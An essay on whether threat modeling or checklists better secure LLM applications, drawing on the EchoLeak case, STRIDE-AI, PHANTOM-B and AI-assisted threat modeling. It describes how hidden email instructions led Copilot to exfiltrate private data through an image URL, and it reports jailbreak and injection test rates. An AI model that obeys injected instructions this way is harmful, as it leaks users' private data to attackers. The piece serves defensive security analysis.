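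The saving is a good reason to begin early, but a team could also begin early with a checklist. The writer of a checklist can also allow for differences between systems. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a list of requirements that reviewers can check one by one, sorted into three levels so that the clinic can aim for a higher level than the pizzeria. Morana's case against checklists therefore depends mostly on the claim that attackers combine weaknesses.

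### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal data from users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with a single email. The attacker hid instructions in the email as invisible text, and the victim didn't have to open it. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise recent emails, even days later, Copilot would retrieve the attacker's email along with private ones, and the model would follow the hidden instructions. These told it to include an image in its answer and to put the most sensitive content it could find into the image's web address. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it would send that address, including the stolen content, to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its own servers.

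In *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything*, the security architect Christian Schneider argues that no single part was broken. The mail system authenticated the email, the retrieval system filtered what it fetched, and both the model and its connections to other tools had access controls. This is his illustration of how such a flaw gets through, since he doesn't cite Microsoft's own reviews.

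Reviewing one part of a system can show only that the part follows its own rules. EchoLeak depended on a combination of rules that each look sensible alone: anyone may send an email, the assistant may read that email alongside private ones, and an answer may include an image from the web.

The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The diagram has 19 elements, counting processes, data stores and outside parties. Reviewing them one at a time would take 19 reviews, but there are 171 possible pairs and far more chains of three or four. The diagram makes the job manageable because it has only 27 data flows, which an analyst can follow from the points where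 an attacker could get in.

Threat modeling doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this. Schneider criticizes threat modeling that takes components one by one and treats attacks as isolated events. An engineer who checked each component in a diagram against STRIDE's six categories could miss EchoLeak, just as a reviewer with a checklist could. PASTA's attack trees connect the steps of an attack, but a team using PASTA would still have had to think of this particular attack.

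A good checklist would probably have caught EchoLeak too, if it covered the links between components. Schneider recommends a very short one, the "lethal trifecta", from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining three things in one AI session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three, but the reviewer would have had to realise that loading an image counts as communicating with the outside.

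Schneider ends with a longer checklist of his own, for each point where data passes between parts of a system. He tells teams they have a gap wherever they can't answer "yes". But "yes" is the dangerous answer to several of his questions, such as whether a public-facing agent can directly instruct one with more privileges. A specialist would notice the mistake, but a team using the list because it has no specialist might not.

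Tracing the attack also helps a team judge whether a fix will work. One common control is an allowlist, which names the only addresses an application may contact. Schneider counts it as a defence against EchoLeak, but he notes that an attacker can hide data in a request to a server already on the list. A team following the stolen data would therefore check whether any permitted server could pass it on, which a reviewer who asked only whether the application had an allowlist would miss.

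### What lists do well

Many teams have nobody who could trace an attack like that. Tarandach and Schoenfield, writing for the software-industry group SAFECode, point out that threat modeling experts are hard to find and many software producers can't get one. A team without an expert can still work through a checklist. Two reviewers with the same list should get similar results, next year's reviewer can repeat the review, and an auditor can see what the team checked.

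Threat models are less consistent. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modeling methods designed for AI to the market-report system, and the methods produced different sets of threats. They also found that the methods offered limited support for some categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, particularly those involving human behaviour or outside suppliers of software and models. They cite an earlier study in which analysts using STRIDE took a relatively long time and missed threats.

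The researchers tested the methods on one system at one small or medium-sized company. They scored the methods against OWASP's list, so finding a threat that wasn't on the list didn't raise a method's score. Even so, the result is a good reason for a team to compare its finished threat model with a list to see what it missed.

It also matters what is on the list. A reviewer could tick every requirement in a standard without once thinking about an attacker, but that is hard to do with a list of threats. Adam Shostack, who led the design of one version of Microsoft's threat modeling tool, has written a list of threats for developers whose software calls an LLM. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, gives them eight to consider, whose initials spell the name:

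- prompt injection
- hallucination, or false output
- anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person
- non-explainability
- training issues, such as poisoned data
- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering
- biases

Shostack intends these to lead a team to specific threats, and warns that a threat may not fit neatly under any of them. He leaves out defences, partly because they change faster than the threats. For a system like Copilot, "prompt injection" would lead a team to ask who can supply text to the model. He also tells teams to ask what data the model can access and where that data could be disclosed, which comes close to describing EchoLeak, though he was writing a year after the flaw became public.

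PHANTOM-B covers only the LLM parts of a system, so a team still needs STRIDE or something like it for the rest. Shostack rates his list as low-effort to learn and use, and MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks as high-effort on both. He doesn't report testing whether teams find more threats with his list. But it includes over-reliance and anthropomorphization, which are both about human behaviour, one of the areas where Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found gaps in the longer methods.

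### Is the AI Testing Guide a checklist?

Although Morana dislikes checklists, he co-leads a guide with a fixed catalogue of 32 tests. His Vienna course suggests that he uses a threat model to decide which of those tests matter. By his description, students build a threat model of an AI application and then turn it into test cases that correspond to numbered tests in the guide.

A clinic that rents its model from a large supplier could skip the test for model theft during development and spend the time testing for leaks of patient data. It could also write tests for its own system. To check for a flaw like EchoLeak, a tester could use an outside account to send the clinic an email with hidden instructions, ask the assistant for a summary, and watch whether the browser contacts an unfamiliar server.

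Teams don't have to work in this order. In the description of their November 2026 course, Meucci and Morana present the guide as a "Comprehensive AI Testing Suite" and don't mention building a threat model first. A hurried team could easily treat the guide as a better checklist, running all 32 tests and declaring the system safe.

If a team chooses its tests from a threat model and overlooks a threat, it will also skip the test that might have revealed it. The clinic could guard against this by running a quick version of every relevant test, then testing its highest-ranked threats in more depth.

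### The STRIDE-AI experiment

Hardly anyone has measured whether threat modeling makes an LLM application safer. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) report a large improvement in one chatbot. They adapted STRIDE's categories to AI, so that tampering, for example, includes poisoning the training data. They used these categories to assess the chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, in a test environment with no real user data.

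The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. At first, 80% of attacks succeeded. The researchers had identified instructions hidden in emails as a likely threat, so they stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to show the model where it began and ended. When they repeated the attacks, 15% succeeded.

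The fall is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of threat modeling. The researchers compared the same chatbot with and without the new defences, so they measured the effect of the defences. A team with a checklist might have chosen the same defences, since prompt injection is the first item in the OWASP Top 10. The web tool that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz built to guide their method includes a "Checklist Engine" that draws on that list.

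The defences dealt with retrieved documents, yet the success rate of direct jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules, fell from 70% to 10%. The researchers don't explain why. Several of the percentages also can't be exact. The researchers report that 85% of role-play attacks succeeded at first, but 85% of the 30 attempts would be 25.5. They may have rounded to the nearest 5%.

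The experiment could count an attack as successful even if it did no harm. In one case, the chatbot said it had made an angry customer an administrator. Under the study's definition, that answer counts as a success whether or not the customer's privileges changed. Someone using PASTA would care a great deal about whether they had changed.

A better experiment would give similar teams the same application and budget, and randomly assign each team to use either a threat model or a checklist. Independent attackers who didn't know which method each team had used would then try to break in with attacks the teams hadn't seen.

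### Can AI make threat modeling faster?

PASTA's seven stages take time and require people from the business as well as engineers. In *PASTA, Attack Trees, Did We Do a Good Job, and the Infrastructure*, a security blogger calls it a "kitchen sink" framework that is meant to do everything at once and is easy to get lost in. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A new way to threat model quickly*, a practitioner describes a lighter exercise in which a group started with two things users wanted and two things attackers wanted, then jumped back and forth as ideas came up.

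Using a language model for some of the threat modeling also saves time, because it can draft a list of assets, threats and attack paths in minutes. Morana teaches this approach and lists prompt templates for it on his website, though he doesn't present it as an answer to complaints about PASTA.

In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that chatbots sound confident whether or not they are right, and that their output is so tedious that reviewers stop paying attention. Judging the output also takes some skill in threat modeling, so the teams that most need help are the least able to check it. He concedes that using an LLM might still be better than doing no threat modeling or leaving it to untrained people.

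His firm saw some of these problems when it taught a course on the subject. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, a student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some students got more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. But Shostack hasn't given up on the idea. Shostack + Associates' *Learn to use AI as a force multiplier for threat modeling* advertises a course on it and says that AI can greatly speed up parts of the work "only when used effectively".

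A more basic problem is that an LLM may invent facts about the system. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 blog post by an unnamed researcher, describes work done at Carnegie Mellon University in summer 2025. Given only a description of a system, the LLMs often made up details of its design and produced threat models that sounded plausible but were naive. The researcher therefore built a tool that interviews the developer until it has enough information, drafts the threat model, and asks the developer to check it.

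The researcher tested the tool on one sample application, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared its output with a reference threat model. The tool found 86% of the threats in the reference, compared with 43% for StrideGPT, an existing tool. Of the threats it listed, 46% were in the reference, compared with 14% for StrideGPT. These percentages would fit a reference list of only seven threats, with the new tool finding six and StrideGPT three. The researcher says the sample is too small for the data to mean anything, and didn't measure whether the tool saved developers time.

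The finding may also be out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and the researcher expects better ones to make the interview tool unnecessary. An AI coding agent can read a program's code and check how the parts connect, so it needs to guess less. The researcher suspects such an agent would already match the tool, but hasn't tested this.

Morana cares most about modeling threats before teams build a system, when there is no code for an agent to read. Even once the code exists, an agent won't find in it how much a clinic would lose if its records leaked, or which losses the clinic is willing to accept. Someone at the clinic has to supply those answers, and the ranking in PASTA's final stage depends on them.
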